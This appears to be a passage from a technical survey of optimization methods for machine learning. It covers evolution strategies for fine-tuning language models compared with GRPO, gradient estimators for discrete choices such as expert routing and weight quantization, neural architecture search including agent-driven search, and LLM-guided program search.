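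Dailey and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that was learning small Sudoku puzzles. At several points in training, they computed 30 independent updates for each population size and measured the improvement. The improvement rose with population size and levelled off at a population of about 30, while the updates kept getting shorter. They found the same levelling off in a 60,000-parameter image classifier that started from random weights, so small populations can work without pretraining too. But small populations don't work for every network, since the integer model did poorly with a population of two.

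Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, provide separate evidence that most directions are nearly flat. On a completely flat surface, ES takes a random walk, and its typical distance from the start after T updates is α√(Td/N), where d is the number of parameters. For their model, d was about 4 billion, with α = 0.00075 and N = 30. The formula predicts distances of 87 after 100 updates and 173 after 400, and they measured 87.3 and 173.0.

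This agreement also explains why distance is a poor measure of learning. The model's accuracy on its tasks improved substantially during these updates, but the useful movement was too small to noticeably change the total distance.

### A better model from worse copies

Dailey and colleagues found that partway through their Sudoku and Countdown runs, the share of the 30 copies that beat the current model fell to almost zero, yet the model continued to improve. From that point, the success of ES could not be explained by a few copies happening to be better than the current model. They called this the ES paradox and also observed it in a second language model and in the image classifier.

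In a space with billions of dimensions, random perturbations with the same sigma all have nearly the same length, about 84 for sigma = 0.001 and 7 billion parameters. The curvature therefore lowers every perturbed copy's reward by a similar amount. Subtracting the population's mean reward removes this shared loss, and the remaining differences can still be used to identify better directions.

The update is much shorter, about 7.6 with these settings. The drop in performance from curvature grows with the square of the distance, so it is only about 1/120 as large for the update as for a copy. Suppose the copies are on average 6 percentage points worse than the current model. Curvature then costs the updated model about 0.05 points, and the model improves if the movement along the gradient gains more than that.

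Dailey and colleagues checked the first part of this explanation by evaluating 300 perturbation directions at several lengths. Directions that scored relatively well at a large sigma also tended to do so at a small one, even when every large perturbation made the model worse. The correlation weakened as the difference between the lengths grew.

To test whether the averaging matters, they ran one experiment with only the best of the 30 directions, shortened to the length of an ordinary ES update. The model improved, but more slowly than with the weighted average of all 30.

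When Dailey and colleagues reduced sigma to a quarter or a tenth of its usual value, more copies beat the current model, but training slowed. The reward is rough at a fine scale because a tiny change in the weights can flip individual answers. At a small sigma, this roughness dominates the estimate, just as evaluation noise does.

If s is the standard deviation of the roughness and Q is the matrix of curvatures, their formula for the best sigma is

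σ = (2s²/tr(Q²))^(1/4),

where tr(Q²) is the sum of the squared curvatures. Quadrupling the roughness therefore doubles the best sigma. A user can't easily measure either quantity in advance, so trying several values is still necessary. The paradox does change how to read a run, because a population full of poor copies isn't by itself a reason to reduce sigma.

### When the copies tie

The choice of reward affects how many copies ES needs. With right-or-wrong rewards, two perturbed models can solve exactly the same number of problems, and then their comparison carries no information. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, estimate how often this happens when ES evaluates each perturbation with both signs. The probability of a tie is approximately

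1/√(4πB·p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)),

where B is the number of problems in the batch, p is the model's accuracy, and ρ is the correlation between the two copies' successes on individual problems. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K with 16 problems, the formula gives 0.186, and Cho and Han measured 0.190. With only 4 problems, a 7-billion-parameter model produced ties about half the time. Larger batches reduce the number of ties, and so does an accuracy closer to 50%.

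Ties alone do not explain why very small populations fail, because with two pairs and a tie probability of 0.19, both pairs tie in fewer than 4% of updates. Cho and Han identified z-scores as the main cause of the failures they observed. With two pairs, z-scores are always +1 and −1, however small the difference between the pairs. Z-scores can also reverse useful information. If adding the noise beats subtracting it by 3 problems in one pair and by 1 in the other, subtracting the mean turns these scores into +1 and −1, so the update moves against the second direction even though that direction also improved the model.

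Cho and Han trained three sizes of Qwen model on GSM8K and on TREC, a question classification task. With two pairs and z-scores, accuracy collapsed in all six cases. When they used the raw differences instead, accuracy improved in five cases and held steady in the sixth, the smallest model on GSM8K. Ba and colleagues, who used populations of around 32, found z-scores important for effective training. The two findings are compatible, because 32 scores give a much better estimate of the mean and standard deviation than two do.

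A continuous reward, such as the log probability that the model gives to the correct text, avoids ties. Cho and Han cite earlier work that fine-tuned models on this kind of reward with a single pair of evaluations. But log probability is differentiable, so backpropagation can compute its gradient exactly, and the benefit of ES here is that it saves memory.

### Large weight changes and forgetting

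The random walk may damage abilities that the training task does not test. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown and repeatedly tested it on HellaSwag, where the model has to choose the most plausible continuation of a short description. With ES, the Countdown score had nearly levelled off after about 200 updates, but the HellaSwag score kept falling and ended about 10% below its peak, while with GRPO the HellaSwag score stayed stable.

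After 500 updates, ES had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had. GRPO left around 95% of the weights almost unchanged, while ES altered nearly all of them. Abdi and colleagues attribute the forgetting to these large, widespread changes. They tested old abilities on only one benchmark and note that a population larger than 30 would reduce the randomness.

Hoy and colleagues found a smaller and less consistent effect when they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on four tasks in sequence. Accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test fell by 3.7 percentage points with ES and rose by 0.8 with GRPO, while the score on an instruction-following test rose by 2.2 points with ES and fell by 1.3 with GRPO. The contrast was sharper in a single run with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Both methods brought Countdown accuracy to about 37%, but after training on the three other tasks, accuracy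 on Countdown was 20% with ES and 40% with GRPO.

The two methods reached similar accuracy with very different weights. In the Qwen model, the ES changes were 87 to 107 times as long as the GRPO changes and almost perpendicular to them. When Hoy and colleagues blended the two sets of weights, accuracy did not collapse for any of the blends. One would expect this if the two solutions differ mainly in flat directions.

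Ba and colleagues dispute that large changes must cause forgetting. They found that the larger individual weight changes produced the gains on the training task, and that keeping only these changes preserved them. With suitable training settings, other abilities remained largely intact. They attribute Abdi and colleagues' earlier results to overfitting, since that study trained on only 200 examples.

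Overfitting cannot fully explain the decline on other tasks. Hoy and colleagues also moved the original model's weights in random directions, which uses no training data and so cannot cause overfitting. Performance on those tasks declined in much the same way as it did along the ES direction. Random movement therefore seems harmless up to some distance and damaging beyond it. Overfitting may add to the damage when the training set is small. An experiment could separate the two causes by varying the number of training examples while keeping the model, step size, population and number of updates fixed, because the length of the random walk does not depend on the data.

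According to the random-walk formula, several changes should limit the damage. Quadrupling the population halves the distance. Halving the step size and doubling the number of updates shortens the random walk by about 30% while keeping the expected progress roughly the same. Both take more computation. Stopping early saves computation but can lower accuracy. On a chemistry task, Hoy and colleagues reached 68.1% after 100 updates and 76.5% after 300, but using 300 updates per task caused much more forgetting in the sequential runs.

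### Stronger baselines and harder tasks

In the abstract of *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu and colleagues say that ES outperforms "established RL implementations", which is a narrower claim than outperforming RL in general. On the Countdown task, their 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 37.3% with ES and 31.0% with GRPO. Abdi and colleagues used the same ES code, model and number of examples, but reached 53.0% with ES and 56.4% with GRPO. They reported the highest validation score of each run, which may partly explain why both of their scores are higher. Because the ranking reversed, the Countdown result doesn't establish a general advantage for ES.

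Abdi and colleagues compared GRPO with ES on four tasks and two small models. GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by less than 5 points. The largest gap was on Countdown with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, where GRPO reached 37.6% and ES 15.2%. With a newer 4-billion-parameter model, Hoy and colleagues found that ES led GRPO on all four of their tasks after 300 updates, by 1.5 to 5.2 points. The studies differ in model size, tuning and length of training, so we can't tell from them which difference matters most.

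Ba and colleagues matched the computation more carefully, using 32 copies for ES and 8 responses per problem for GRPO. This four-to-one ratio fits the operation counts, because GRPO needs one forward pass to generate a response and about three times as much computation to train on it with backpropagation. After training on GSM8K or on DeepScaleR, a harder set of mathematics problems, GRPO improved pass@1, the accuracy of a single answer, more than ES did. ES did better on pass@16 and pass@32, the chances that at least one of 16 or 32 answers is correct.

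These measures can rank models differently. A model that always solves one of two problems and never solves the other scores 50% on both pass@1 and pass@16, while a model that solves each problem 40% of the time scores 40% on pass@1 but nearly 100% on pass@16. GRPO tends to concentrate probability on answers that already succeed. In 15 of 18 comparisons after GSM8K training, the GRPO-trained model scored below the original on both pass@16 and pass@32. ES raised the average of all three measures. Ba and colleagues note that *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared ES with published reinforcement-learning models on mathematics benchmarks.

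Ba and colleagues give a partial explanation. Copies with different strengths are more likely to produce at least one correct answer than the same number of attempts by a single model with their average success rate. For example, two copies with success rates of 10% and 50% succeed at least once in 55% of cases, while two attempts by a model with a 30% success rate do so in 51%. But the final model is a single set of weights, and the proof that it inherits this advantage assumes that the update preserves enough of the population's success rate.

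The better choice therefore depends on how people will use the model. ES's wider coverage is valuable when a program can check many answers and keep a correct one, but GRPO's larger gain in pass@1 matters more when the user sees only one answer. Ba and colleagues also split the training budget between GRPO and ES, running them in either order, to combine the strengths of both. EGGROLL can optimize pass@k directly, because ES needs only a score for each copy of the model, and that score can depend on a set of answers.

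## Choosing among discrete options inside a model and its architecture

Developers can estimate a gradient for a discrete choice in several ways, but every method needs an objective that scores some wrong answers better than others. In the parity problem, the network has to find a hidden subset of bits, and every wrong guess predicts the labels no better than a coin toss, even if it is wrong about only one bit out of 30.

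### Why no estimator repairs parity

The bound of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues follows from this lack of partial credit. Label an even count +1 and an odd count −1, and let g(x) be the derivative of the network's output on string x with respect to its weights. For a squared loss, the gradient is the average of (output − label) · g(x). Only the average of label · g(x), which is the correlation of g with the correct rule, depends on the hidden subset. The candidate rules are uncorrelated with one another, so the squared correlations of g with all of them sum to at most G², the average squared length of g. With N candidates, the average squared correlation is at most G²/N.

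For 30 bits, N is about a billion, so the part of the gradient that depends on the answer typically has length at most G/32,768. A gradient averaged over n random examples contains sampling noise with length on the order of G/√n. This noise shrinks to the size of the answer-dependent part only when n reaches about a billion, roughly the number of different 30-bit strings.

Smoothing only averages such gradients, so it adds no information. Evolution strategies gain nothing by avoiding derivatives, because they estimate the same average from function values.

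The bound applies to averaged gradients, and other algorithms can solve parity easily. Each labelled string gives a linear equation, modulo 2, about which bits belong to the subset. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) notes that Gaussian elimination solves these equations with a number of examples proportional to the number of bits. For 30 bits, 40 random strings are almost always enough. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) describes the 2017 bound as strong evidence, but not proof, that stochastic gradient descent cannot learn parity, since the right algorithm can reconstruct the rule from gradients on individual examples.

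Ordinary training can learn parity if the labels contain more information. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed networks several images at once, each of a line that sloped up or down, and asked for the parity of the slopes. Networks that also received a label for each image did better after 2,500 updates than networks trained only on the final parity did after 20,000. The gap grew as they added images, and eventually the networks trained only on the final parity made no progress in that time.

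Kim and Suzuki went further and supervised every intermediate result. Their transformer combines the hidden bits in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. If each step receives the true results of the earlier steps during training, the transformer learns the rule in a single gradient update. With 30 bits, the transformer first has to pick pairs from 435 possibilities instead of one subset from a billion, so the gradient contains a usable signal.

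After training, the network can give the answer without writing out these steps. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn the parity of a hidden subset of its input bits from step-by-step labels, and then learn to output the answer directly. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves a similar result for a deeper transformer, with one training stage for each doubling of the subset's size.

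### Three estimates for a choice between two options

Most discrete choices inside a model are easier to optimize than parity, because changing one of them usually changes the loss in an informative way. Suppose a model picks z = 1 with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and z = 0 otherwise, and the loss is (z − 0.4)². The loss is 0.16 for z = 0 and 0.36 for z = 1, so the model should always pick 0. The average loss is 0.16 + 0.2p, and its slope with respect to θ is 0.2p(1 − p). At p = 0.2 the slope is 0.032, so gradient descent lowers θ and makes z = 1 less likely.

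The score-function estimate, which GRPO applies to sampled tokens, multiplies the loss of the sampled option by z − p, the derivative of that option's log probability. Sampling option 1 gives 0.36 × 0.8 = 0.288, and sampling option 0 gives 0.16 × (−0.2) = −0.032. With probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, these estimates average exactly 0.032, the true slope, but their standard deviation is 0.128, four times the slope. Subtracting the average loss of 0.2 before multiplying cuts the standard deviation to 0.048 without changing the average estimate.

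The straight-through estimate needs a loss that is differentiable with respect to z. The forward pass uses the sampled 0 or 1, but the backward pass treats z as p. The estimate is therefore 2(z − 0.4) · p(1 − p), which is 0.192 for option 1 and −0.128 for option 0. Its average is −0.064, which has the wrong sign. An optimizer that follows it settles at p = 0.4, because the loss would be lowest at z = 0.4 if z could take that value. The average loss there is 0.24, compared with 0.16 for always picking option 0.

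Gumbel-softmax, which Jang and colleagues introduced in 2016, replaces the choice with a random mixture of the options. Adding independent Gumbel noise to each option's log probability and picking the option with the largest total gives an exact sample from the original probabilities. Gumbel-softmax instead weights each option in proportion to e^(total/τ), for a temperature τ. In the example, the log probabilities are −1.61 and −0.22. With noise of 1.5 and 0.3, the totals are −0.11 and 0.08. The weight on option 1 is then 0.45 at τ = 1 and 0.13 at τ = 0.1, so lowering the temperature brings the mixture closer to a single option.

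The mixture varies smoothly with θ, so the computer can differentiate through it. At τ = 1 the average slope is −0.009, which still has the wrong sign. At τ = 0.1 it is 0.023, much closer to the true slope of 0.032, but the standard deviation rises from 0.06 to 0.25.

For a single choice, the score-function estimate with the average loss subtracted is clearly the best. This changes when a model makes many choices. Suppose it makes 100 independent choices whose losses add up. The score-function estimate multiplies each choice's term by the total loss, so random variation in the losses from the other 99 choices adds noise. The other two estimates avoid this noise by differentiating the loss with respect to each choice separately.

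| Estimate (exact slope 0.032) | Average | Standard deviation, 1 choice | Standard deviation, 100 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score function | 0.032 | 0.13 | 8 |
| Score function, average loss subtracted | 0.032 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Straight-through | −0.064 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Gumbel-softmax, τ = 1 | −0.009 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Gumbel-softmax, τ = 0.1 | 0.023 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The straight-through estimate works better when the options are many small steps in order. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a model whose output passed through a staircase function, which has a slope of zero almost everywhere. They replaced the zero slope with 1 in the backward pass. The model trained faster and was more accurate than when they replaced the staircase with a sloped approximation or treated each of its 55 steps as a separate class. The staircase's output never falls as its input rises, so a slope of 1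 has the right sign.

### Routing tokens to experts

Many large language models are mixtures of experts. Each expert is a small network, and a router sends every token to a few of them, so most of the weights are not used for any one token. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 896 experts, of which 16 process each token. There are about 7 × 10³³ ways to pick 16 experts from 896.

The router in a mixture-of-experts model scores each expert, keeps the highest-scoring ones, and adds up their outputs with weights that depend on the scores. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) describes the usual approximation, which sends the gradient only through the selected experts. Training can then adjust the balance among those experts, but the gradient doesn't show whether an unselected expert would have done better. As with a contact in a simulator,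 the derivative misses the jump when the selection changes.

Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) describes a one-trillion-parameter model whose training uses a straight-through estimate to update the scores of all experts. The forward pass normalizes the weights over the selected experts only, but the backward pass uses the derivatives of a softmax over all experts, in which raising one expert's score lowers the weights of the others.

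Suppose the softmax probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the router selects the first two experts. The ordinary gradient for the third expert's score is zero. If the loss rises at a rate of 1 with the weight on each selected expert, the straight-through gradient for the third score is −(0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2) = −0.16 at a temperature of 1. Gradient descent then raises the third score, which makes that expert more likely to run next time. The third expert never processed the token, so this update reflects only the poor results of the selected experts.

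DenseMixer gets that missing information by running every expert during training. According to *ProbMoE* (2026), DenseMixer's router gradient includes a term for each expert that measures how that expert's output would change the loss. After training, users still run only the selected experts. But in a model like Kimi K3, training this way would multiply the experts' forward computation by 56.

*Principled Top-k Selection for Language Models with Hybrid Gradients* (2026) uses the score-function approach. Its method samples the experts from the router's probabilities, and one forward pass then yields an unbiased gradient estimate. The method outperformed those it was compared with at several total expert counts.

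Some designs avoid learning the choice. In DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek (2026) replaced the ordinary layers at the start of the network with expert layers in which a fixed hash function assigns experts by token, so each of these layers sends the word "the" to the same experts in every context. In the later layers, DeepSeek balances the load across experts mainly with a rule from its previous model. The rule adds a small bias to each expert's score when the router selects experts. It lowers the bias for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones, without using gradients.

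Shanghai AI Laboratory also balances the load by restricting which experts can be chosen. It divides the experts into eight groups, one for each device, and selects the best expert from each group for every token. Every device then does the same amount of work, but a token can't use two experts from the same group.

### Training weights that take only a few values

Developers round weights to save memory and speed up inference. Rounding is a step function whose derivative is zero everywhere except at the steps, where it is undefined, so gradient descent can't use it. Developers usually train with a straight-through estimate instead. The program keeps a precise copy of every weight, rounds it for the forward pass, and applies the gradient for the rounded weight to the precise copy.

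Suppose the allowed values are −1, 0 and 1, and a master weight of 0.30 rounds to 0. If each update adds 0.01, the rounded weight stays at 0 for 20 updates and becomes 1 on the 21st. Without the master copy, rounding would erase each update.

The bias is usually much smaller than in the two-option example. With uniform noise one step wide added before rounding, the average rounded value equals the original weight, so the smoothed staircase has a slope of exactly 1, which is the slope the straight-through estimate uses. The remaining error comes from the loss's curvature between allowed values, and it grows as those values get further apart.

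*Tequila* (2025) describes this procedure for ternary models, whose weights are −1, 0 or 1 times a shared scale. Developers discard the master copy after training. Each ternary weight then takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits, compared with the usual 16. *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 2 billion parameters that was ternary from the start of training and was trained on 4 trillion tokens. It reports that the model performed on par with leading full-precision open models of similar size.

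Larger models mostly use four bits, and only for some of their weights. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking store experts in four-bit formats but keep the router, attention and output layers at higher precision. The experts take up most of the memory, so rounding them provides most of the memory savings. DeepSeek-V4 also has four-bit experts. During its later training, DeepSeek rounded the 32-bit master weights to four bits in the forward pass and sent the gradient straight back to the master weights.

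NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) reduces the experts to about two bits per weight, which shrinks a 148 GB model to 22.1 GB. NVIDIA trained the rounded model to match the original's output probabilities. The best learning rate was 1 × 10⁻⁵, about twice the value that had worked for four-bit models. One likely reason is that master weights have to move further before a coarsely rounded weight changes. In NVIDIA's tests, a larger network with fewer bits per weight was more accurate than a smaller network with more bits.

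Sarkar and colleagues' integer-only network needed no such estimate because they trained it with ES.

### Architecture search before large language models

A designer can treat a network's architecture as a set of discrete choices. DARTS (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2019) relaxes these choices into mixtures. Each connection has a list of candidate operations, such as convolutions of several sizes, pooling, and a skip connection that copies its input unchanged. During the search, the connection computes all of them and outputs their weighted sum, with weights given by a softmax over learned parameters α.

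The inner loop trains the operations' weights on one part of the data, and the outer loop adjusts α to lower the loss on another part. Computing the exact meta-gradient would require training the network to convergence for every value of α, so DARTS either differentiates through a single inner update or ignores the effect of α on the inner weights. After the search, it keeps the operation to which α gives the largest weight on each connection and trains the resulting network from scratch. The search took a few days on one graphics processor.

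A mixture of operations can work well even when no single operation in it does. If one operation returns 1, another returns −1 and the target is 0, an equal mixture matches the target exactly, but either operation alone is off by 1.

Zela and colleagues showed in 2020 that, on several search problems, DARTS ended up with architectures made mostly of skip connections. The validation loss of the mixture kept improving, but the final networks performed poorly. A common explanation is that a skip connection works immediately, whereas a convolution has to be trained first, so the outer loop gives the skip connection more weight early on. They also found that the failures coincided with sharp curvature of the validation loss with respect to α. Replacing a mixture with a single operation is a large move in α, which raises the loss more when the curvature is sharp. Stopping the search when the curvature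 began to rise, or regularizing the inner training more strongly, gave better architectures.

Regularized evolution trains every candidate as a separate network instead of using mixtures. Real and colleagues (2019) kept a population of 100 architectures. At each step, they drew 25 at random, made a small change to a copy of the best one, trained the result and added it to the population. They then removed the oldest architecture, even if it was one of the best. An architecture that scored well through a lucky training run therefore disappears unless its descendants also score well. The search trained about 20,000 networks on 450 graphics processors over a week. A scaled-up version of the best architecture reached 83.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a record at the time.

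Li and Talwalkar (2019) then tested how much of this success depended on the search algorithm. They trained one set of shared weights while picking a random architecture at each update, used these weights to rank random architectures, and trained the best from scratch. On a standard language-modeling task, this random search reached a perplexity of 55.5, against 55.7 for DARTS. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. On the CIFAR-10 image benchmark, the error was 2.85%, against 2.76% for DARTS. The candidates came from spaces people had designed around components known to work, so even a random choice was usually good. Researchers therefore need to compare a new search method with random search in the same space.

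### Searching for a cheaper version of a trained model

Current architecture search often starts from a trained language model and looks for a more efficient version of it. The candidates can reuse the model's weights, and the original model's outputs provide a detailed training signal, so the search doesn't have to train each candidate from scratch.

*DASH* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the relaxation from DARTS to the attention layers of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each of the 35 searchable layers can keep full attention, look back only 512 tokens, or use linear attention, which compresses the earlier text into a fixed-size state. This gives about 5 × 10¹⁶ combinations.

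The method first trains a linear replacement for every layer to imitate the original, then freezes all these weights and learns only the mixing numbers. Every option is therefore ready before the search starts, unlike in DARTS, where untrained convolutions compete with skip connections that need no training. Full attention would still be chosen everywhere because it matches the original model exactly, so the loss includes a penalty of 1 for a full-attention layer, 0.125 for a 512-token layer and 0 for a linear one.

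Chen and colleagues lowered the softmax temperature from 1 to 0.1 during the search to narrow the gap between the mixture and the final choice. With the smallest attention budget, this reduced the number of layers with no clear winner from nine to four. The final score on RULER, a test of retrieving information from long texts, rose from 68.9 to 73.2, although the resulting model used slightly more attention. With the largest budget, the score rose by only 0.3 points.

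A search processes 12.3 million tokens and takes about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. The final model then trains on another 600 million tokens. With a budget equivalent to about five full-attention layers, it scored 73.6 on RULER, compared with 44.1 for evenly spaced full-attention layers and 70.8 for the best earlier method for ranking layers. With a budget of about 18 layers, it scored 91.4, compared with 80.3 for even spacing and 90.6 for the earlier method. Careful selection therefore made more difference at the smaller budget.

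Chen and colleagues also compared their models with Jet-Nemotron, which NVIDIA developed using a search that took 200 billion tokens. Their model with a budget of nine layers scored 87.6 on RULER, while the two Jet-Nemotron models scored about 84. On the MMLU knowledge test it scored 62.6, between the smaller Jet-Nemotron's 60.9 and the larger one's 65.2. The comparison shows that a narrow search can take very little compute, but it can't isolate the effect of the search method, because the models differ in size, starting point and training, and Jet-Nemotron's search covered more kinds of design decision.

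NVIDIA's Puzzle (2024) makes similar choices with integer programming instead of a mixture. It measures how much each replacement block harms the original model, then finds the combination with the least total harm within limits on memory and speed. NVIDIA used it to derive a 51-billion-parameter model from a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Adding up separate measurements makes the search manageable but ignores interactions between layers, which a relaxation of the whole model can account for.

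NVIDIA used a Gumbel-softmax search to derive Nemotron 3.5 Bolt from a 120-billion-parameter parent model with 40 expert layers of 512 experts each. For each layer, the search chose how many experts to keep and how wide to make them. The final model uses five different expert counts and four widths. Those options alone allow 20⁴⁰, or about 10⁵², combinations across the 40 layers.

NVIDIA first sorted the experts in each layer by importance, so a layer that keeps 304 experts keeps the first 304. During the search, each layer uses a weighted mixture of possible cut-offs. If cut-offs of 240, 304 and 368 have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, expert 100 runs at full strength, expert 300 at half strength and expert 350 at 0.2. The loss measures how far the model's predictions are from the parent's, and a second term penalizes models that miss the target size by more than 5%. Unlike Chen and colleagues,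 NVIDIA trained the model's weights during the search.

The choice of architecture was settled within 8 billion tokens, and training the chosen model took another 112 billion. Before further training and rounding, the resulting 74-billion-parameter model averaged 54.7 on nine benchmarks, compared with 57.6 for its parent.

An architecture search can also target a single task. *Distill-then-Replace* (2026) looks for the hybrid with the most linear-attention layers among those that keep at least 95% of the original model's validation performance. The best hybrids matched or beat the original in 132 of 162 combinations of three language models, three kinds of linear attention and 18 tasks. Each hybrid was chosen for one task, so this result is only weak evidence about general-purpose models, which must use the same hybrid for every task.

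### Agents that propose new architectures

All these searches choose from a list that people wrote in advance, but a language model can write the list instead. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model designs a starting architecture and a set of variations on it, and a conventional algorithm searches among them. Using the language model to design the search space fits Li and Talwalkar's finding that this design can matter more than the search algorithm.

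Other systems let agents propose and test each architecture. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had agents run 1,773 experiments on linear attention and reported 105 state-of-the-art designs. The best design's improvement over DeltaNet, an existing design, was nearly three times that of Mamba2, another well-known design.

In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) worked with a much smaller budget of 80 proposals. Their team consisted of 16 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each with background material from a different scientific field. A scheduler favoured agents whose recent proposals had improved on the best design so far, but also gave turns to agents with few attempts. Two reviewers checked each proposal before another agent wrote the code. The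 team trained 63 candidates, each with 150 million parameters and the same amount of computation.

The baseline, Gated DeltaNet-2, uses a matrix as its memory. The best design adds a single vector that stores information useful for every query. When a prediction is wrong, the model corrects the vector first, then fits the matrix to the remaining error. Four agents contributed to this design. One earlier revision updated the matrix first, which improved language modeling but weakened retrieval, so another agent reversed the order.

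During the search, the design raised the score on a quick retrieval test from 28.9% to 50.0%, but the score on the full retrieval test rose only from 25.8% to 29.8%. Some of this difference may come from choosing the best of 63 candidates on the quick test, which favours designs that suit that test. Liu and colleagues then trained the design with 1.3 billion parameters, and it beat the baseline in every category. Perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from 16.05 to 15.74, and average accuracy on common-sense questions rose from 52.7% to 54.5%, but its lead on the full retrieval test shrank to 0.4 points.

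The team's organization affected the results. The full team scored 1.04 on a combined measure of improvement over the baseline. It scored 0.54 without the scientific backgrounds, 0.56 without the agents' private notes, and 0.76 when all agents had equal turns. Every version used the same language model, so the comparison does not show how well a simpler search would have done with 80 attempts.

The choice of objective also changed what the agents found. When Liu and colleagues rewarded only language modeling, the best design had a perplexity of 46.4 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, compared with 52.3 for the design from the main search. But its retrieval accuracy was 26.7%, about 3 points lower than that of the main search's design.

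## Searching over programs

The agents that designed linear-attention layers wrote their proposals as code, so they weren't limited to a fixed list of options. Developers can search for optimizers, scheduling rules and GPU routines in the same way. They can't use gradient descent on source code, because a small change to a program's text can do anything from leaving its output unchanged to crashing it.

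A loop that adds up a list of n numbers might count i from 0 and continue while i < n. Replacing < with <= makes it read past the end of the list, and deleting one bracket stops the program from running. Renaming every variable changes far more characters but leaves the result the same. Programs also can't be usefully averaged, which rules out applying evolution strategies (ES) to their text. Two programs may both sort a list correctly, one by merging and one by swapping neighbours, but a program made of half the lines of each almost certainly won't.

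### Relaxing a program into probabilities

A program becomes differentiable if each unknown part is a mixture of options, as in the DARTS search over architectures. *TerpreT* (Gaunt, Kushman and colleagues, 2016) compared this approach with older program synthesis methods. Its relaxed interpreter runs all the options at once and computes the probability of each output. Suppose an unknown instruction adds with probability 0.7 and multiplies with probability 0.3. Given 2 and 3, it returns 5 with probability 0.7 and 6 with probability 0.3. If the correct output is 6, gradient descent makes multiplying more likely.

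In one comparison, every method got the same 5 to 16 examples of inputs and outputs for each of 12 small tasks, such as flipping the bits on a tape or adding binary numbers with logic gates. Gradient descent solved only six, even with many restarts and a search over its settings. An integer programming solver and the logic solver Z3 solved eight each. Sketch, a synthesis system based on constraint solving, solved all 12 within a four-hour limit. On a circuit that adds three bits, gradient descent failed in all 2,400 runs, while Z3 found a solution in 1.9 seconds.

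The relaxation can fail even on a simple puzzle. In a ring of bits, the first bit must be 0 and every bit must equal its neighbours, so all must be 0. Gradient descent adjusts each bit's probability μ of being 1. If one group of bits drifts towards 0 and another towards 1, a bit on the border has a 0 on one side and a 1 on the other. Its two constraints hold with probabilities 1 − μ and μ, and the product of these is largest at μ = 0.5, so the bit stays there. The settled bits on either side have no gradient to move them.

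Gaunt and colleagues prove that the number of these dead ends grows exponentially with the length of the ring. From random starting points, plain gradient descent succeeded every time with 4 bits, in 53% of runs with 8, in 14% with 16 and never with 32. The other solvers solve this puzzle easily. In the hidden-subset parity problem the gradient contains almost no information, whereas here it is informative but leads to dead ends that the relaxation created.

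Spare capacity helped gradient descent but generally slowed the constraint solvers. Gradient descent's success rate at building a NAND gate rose from 36% to 60% when it was allowed three logic gates instead of two. None of the methods could write a program that merges two sorted lists, a standard beginner's exercise, even in 40 hours.

### The search loop

Program search leaves the code discrete and needs only a score for each version. It repeats four steps:

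1. A database stores earlier programs with their scores. At the start, it may contain only one simple working version.
2. A proposer takes one or more stored programs and writes a changed version. It may make random edits, or it may be a language model whose prompt contains the earlier programs and a description of the task.
3. An evaluator runs the new program on test cases and returns a score, or rejects the program if it crashes or breaks a rule.
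4. A selection rule determines which programs stay in the database and which ones the proposer edits next.

FunSearch (2023) used this loop with a language model as the proposer. It evolves a single Python function, while its successor, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), can change arbitrary blocks of code (*ImprovEvolve*, 2026). AlphaEvolve combines a fast Gemini model, which supplies many ideas, with a stronger one that supplies fewer but better suggestions.

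Always editing the highest-scoring program can trap the search, so many systems keep a varied set of programs. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) describes two ways that OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, does this. OpenEvolve maintains separate populations, called islands, that occasionally exchange programs. It also uses a MAP-Elites archive, which groups programs by features such as length and keeps the best in each group, so a short program can survive even if longer ones score higher. In most of these systems, the language model writes each candidate in one request. AgenticEvolve instead uses an agent that runs its own experiments before submitting a program for scoring.

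### From random edits to language models

AutoML-Zero (Real et al., 2020) evolved learning algorithms by randomly editing programs made of basic mathematical operations. Starting from empty programs, the search found small neural networks trained by gradient descent.

In 2023, Xiangning Chen and colleagues used a related search to find Lion, a simpler optimizer than Adam. Lion mixes 90% of a running average of past gradients with 10% of the latest gradient and keeps only the sign of the result. If the average is 0.5 and the latest gradient is −2, the mixture is 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25, so Lion lowers the weight by one step size. It would lower the weight by the same amount if the mixture were 25. Lion stores one running average per weight, while Adam stores two.

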